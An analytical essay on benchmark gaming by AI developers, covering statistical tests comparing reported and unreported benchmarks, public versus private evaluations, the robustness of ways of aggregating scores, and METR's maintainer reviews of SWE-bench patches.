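Ho and colleagues looked for gaming by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that developers had "optimized for" and once from other benchmarks. They put a benchmark in the first group if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. If developers were gaming those benchmarks, the first estimate should be higher.

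The unreported benchmarks were mostly newer and harder, so the team used only tests from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had the most data. The scale has no natural zero, so each comparison needed an anchor, a benchmark included in both sets with its difficulty and slope fixed. The team repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the results.

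Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. To see whether chance could explain this, the team repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and remeasured the difference. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22, so the difference is not statistically significant.

At 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is about two and a half months of progress. The paper gives a sixth of a year, which fits better with the faster pace it estimates since April 2024, 0.69 units a year. A difference of 0.12 units is slightly smaller than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. On a benchmark like those in the example above, it would raise a score of 50% to 59%. Under the paper's formula relating ability to METR's time horizon, it makes the horizon about 56% longer.

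This is small compared with several years of progress, but not compared with the differences between rival models. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other.

### What the null result can't rule out

Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for benchmarks or reported scores strategically. This does not show that there was little gaming, and their test would have missed a good deal of it.

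The test has little statistical power. An average p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 units implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 units if the test was two-sided, or 0.16 if it was one-sided. The difference would have had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant, which is four to six months of progress. Even a true difference of that size would go undetected about half the time. Gaming could therefore have reordered the whole top ten without producing a significant result.

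The classification is also rough, because a developer can publish a score without training for the test, or train for it without publishing a score. If even one developer reports a score on a benchmark, the benchmark goes in the optimised set for every model, including those whose developers ignored it. FrontierMath is in that set, although only OpenAI had access to most of its questions. These errors make the two sets more alike and shrink the measured difference between them.

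The date filter, though well motivated, removed GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, which feature in much of the evidence on memorised questions and practice with a test's format. The team also avoided models heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for measuring general progress, but it leaves out some of the most likely cases of gaming.

Gaming that raises all models equally is even harder to detect, because the equation depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If every model gained 0.3 units on the nine reported benchmarks, the calculation could lower those benchmarks' estimated difficulty by 0.3 units and leave the models' estimated abilities unchanged. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because an anchor free of gaming keeps the abilities where they were, and an inflated one raises both estimates.

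Equal gaming doesn't change the ranking, so it does no harm here if an average misses it. But an average can also miss unequal gaming. Suppose half the models gain 0.24 units on the reported benchmarks and the other half gain nothing. The calculation can treat the benchmarks as 0.12 units easier, which leaves the first half about 0.12 units too high and the second half about 0.12 units too low. The average difference is then zero, but two equally able models, one from each half, are 0.24 units apart. A test for changes in the ranking would have to compare the two estimates for each model, or at least for each developer.

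Google DeepMind funded the work, employs two of the five authors, and has models in the data. But the code is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

### Private tests since then

Epoch AI still updates the scale, which it has adjusted and now calls the Epoch Capabilities Index, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the gaming test on 2026 models. The nearest equivalents compare scores on public tests with scores on private ones.

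*GIM* (2026) estimates the ability of 47 model configurations on a new benchmark, once from its 615 public questions and once from its 205 private ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. The median gap between them was 0.13 on the ability scale, or about 3 percentage points near a score of 50%. No model did systematically better on the public questions. This is a cleaner comparison than one between different benchmarks. However, the public questions had only just been released, so few of the models could have trained on them, and the result is more useful as a baseline for later models than as evidence about gaming.

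CAISI has found larger differences between public and private tests. It uses a common scale like that of Ho and colleagues but includes benchmarks that developers can't see. NIST reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. At 0.55 units a year, the six-month difference between these estimates would be about 0.27 units, more than twice the average difference that Ho and colleagues found. DeepSeek could have reached its higher figure without gaming any single test, by reporting the tests on which its model does well.

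CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a comparison within one field. PortBench, a private benchmark, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, public | PortBench, private |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
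| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also swap ranks between the two tests. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Answer lookup probably isn't the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model gained almost nothing from it on SWE-Bench Pro but falls nearly as far on the private test as GLM-5.2 does. Rewriting a whole program differs from fixing one bug, and some models may be worse at it. The private test is good evidence that the public ranking doesn't carry over to other programming work, but weaker evidence that anyone gamed the public test.

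### Datasets as voters

The way an evaluator combines scores also affects how easily gaming can change the overall ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* models this as election fraud. Each dataset in a benchmark is a voter that ranks the models, and a developer "bribes" a voter by training on that dataset. The paper measures robustness as the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to put a given model first.

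Whether gaming changes the overall ranking depends heavily on the voting rule used to combine results across datasets. Suppose a benchmark has ten datasets and 20 models. The leader averages 75% and comes first on every dataset, while a developer's model averages 70% and comes third on every one. With simple averaging, the developer's model needs 50 more points in total to catch the leader. If it scores 40% on the hardest dataset, training on that dataset alone could add 60 points, enough to pass the leader.

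If the models are ranked by mean win rate, each model's score is the share of rivals it beats on each dataset, averaged across the datasets. This is equivalent to giving 19 points for first place on a dataset, 18 for second, and so on. The leader has 190 points and the developer's model has 170. Moving from third to first on one dataset, by any margin, gains the model 2 points and takes 1 from the leader, so the gap closes by only 3. The developer has to train on seven of the ten datasets to close the gap of 20.

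The paper calculates robustness for two real leaderboards, one with 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and the other with 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The table gives the median number of datasets needed, both for all models and for the quarter of models with the highest average scores. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it scores at least as high as each rival on at least half of the datasets.

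| Way of combining scores | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BBH, all models | BBH, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median score | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Mean win rate is the hardest ranking method to game on both leaderboards. Under simple averaging, gaming only six or seven of MMLU's 57 subjects is enough to put a typical strong model in first place. Models already near the top are the easiest to lift into first place, and their developers have the most to gain.

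These numbers are for the case where training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else. Real contamination usually raises the score less, so a developer might need to train on more datasets. But training on one dataset can also raise scores on similar ones, in which case the developer would need fewer.

A more serious weakness is that the measure counts datasets as if each took separate effort to train on. The paper's reason is that training on more datasets costs more and is easier to detect. But all of MMLU's subjects are public, and a developer that collects one by accident may well collect the rest. If training on 57 subjects is almost as easy as training on seven, changing the voting rule gives little protection.

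Mean win rate also has a drawback, because a model's rank can depend on which other models are on the list. Partly for this reason, Stanford's HELM project switched from mean win rate to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Fleisig and colleagues exploited a similar dependence in Chatbot Arena when they raised models' ranks by adding copies of a chosen rival.

### What the complexity result guarantees

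The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. NP-hardness guarantees much less protection than encryption offers.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as benchmarks grow, and real benchmarks are small. The whole analysis, which found the exact minimum number of datasets a developer would have to train on for every model on both leaderboards, took about two hours on a laptop. A developer could also settle for an approximate answer. A known fast method finds a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum plus one, so if 20 datasets would be enough, it needs at most 31. In practice, the protection comes from the number of datasets a developer has to train on, rather than the difficulty of computing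 it.

### Code that passes but isn't good enough to merge

Comparing benchmarks with each other can't show whether a higher score means more useful work, because all of them may reward the same wrong thing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a different kind of measurement, in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, so their approval is close to what a programmer has to obtain in practice.

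The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and covered 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

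After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points higher on average in the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency. Some of these patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

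Most of this gap probably comes from narrow tests rather than from gaming. SWE-bench's tests don't check whether code is readable, so a model can pass them without gaming and still produce a patch that no maintainer wants. Patches rejected because the bug remained are more ambiguous, since they could have passed because of either a lenient test or a deliberate trick. But CAISI rarely found such tricks in its own SWE-bench logs.

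The study would also fail to detect memorisation, the best-documented kind of inflation on this benchmark. A model that has memorised the published fix submits code the project once accepted, so memorisation should raise both the maintainers' approval rate and the test score. To separate the effects of memorisation and narrow tests, an evaluator could ask maintainers to review patches for new bugs that have no published fix. Any remaining gap between the test score and the approval rate would come mainly from the narrowness of the tests.

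A narrow test can still distort a ranking. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, which is effectively a tie. But METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models, so a team that has to maintain the code would have reason to prefer Opus 4.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening.

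### Whether developers work faster

Another outside check is to measure how long people take with and without AI. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026). The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own. Those scores could still be accurate, because an expert using a model that can solve half of a set of tasks may still lose time writing instructions and checking the answers.

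The result is also out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up considerably, but the follow-up experiment can't show by how much. Many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expected the most benefit were the most likely to stay away, so the new data probably understate the speed-up. METR (2026) adds that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have changed who volunteered, and that it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

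Some benchmarks try to measure useful work with tasks modelled on paid professional jobs. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tests whether they add anything to a general index of ability, using leading models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The work-based benchmarks did not form a distinct group under a rule fixed in advance, but describing models by several abilities instead of one predicted their scores on these benchmarks slightly better. A company that already knows a model's general ranking may therefore learn only a little more from a work-based benchmark. It could learn more by having its own programmers review 50 of the model's patches. This would measure the approval rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a gap as large as the one METR found.
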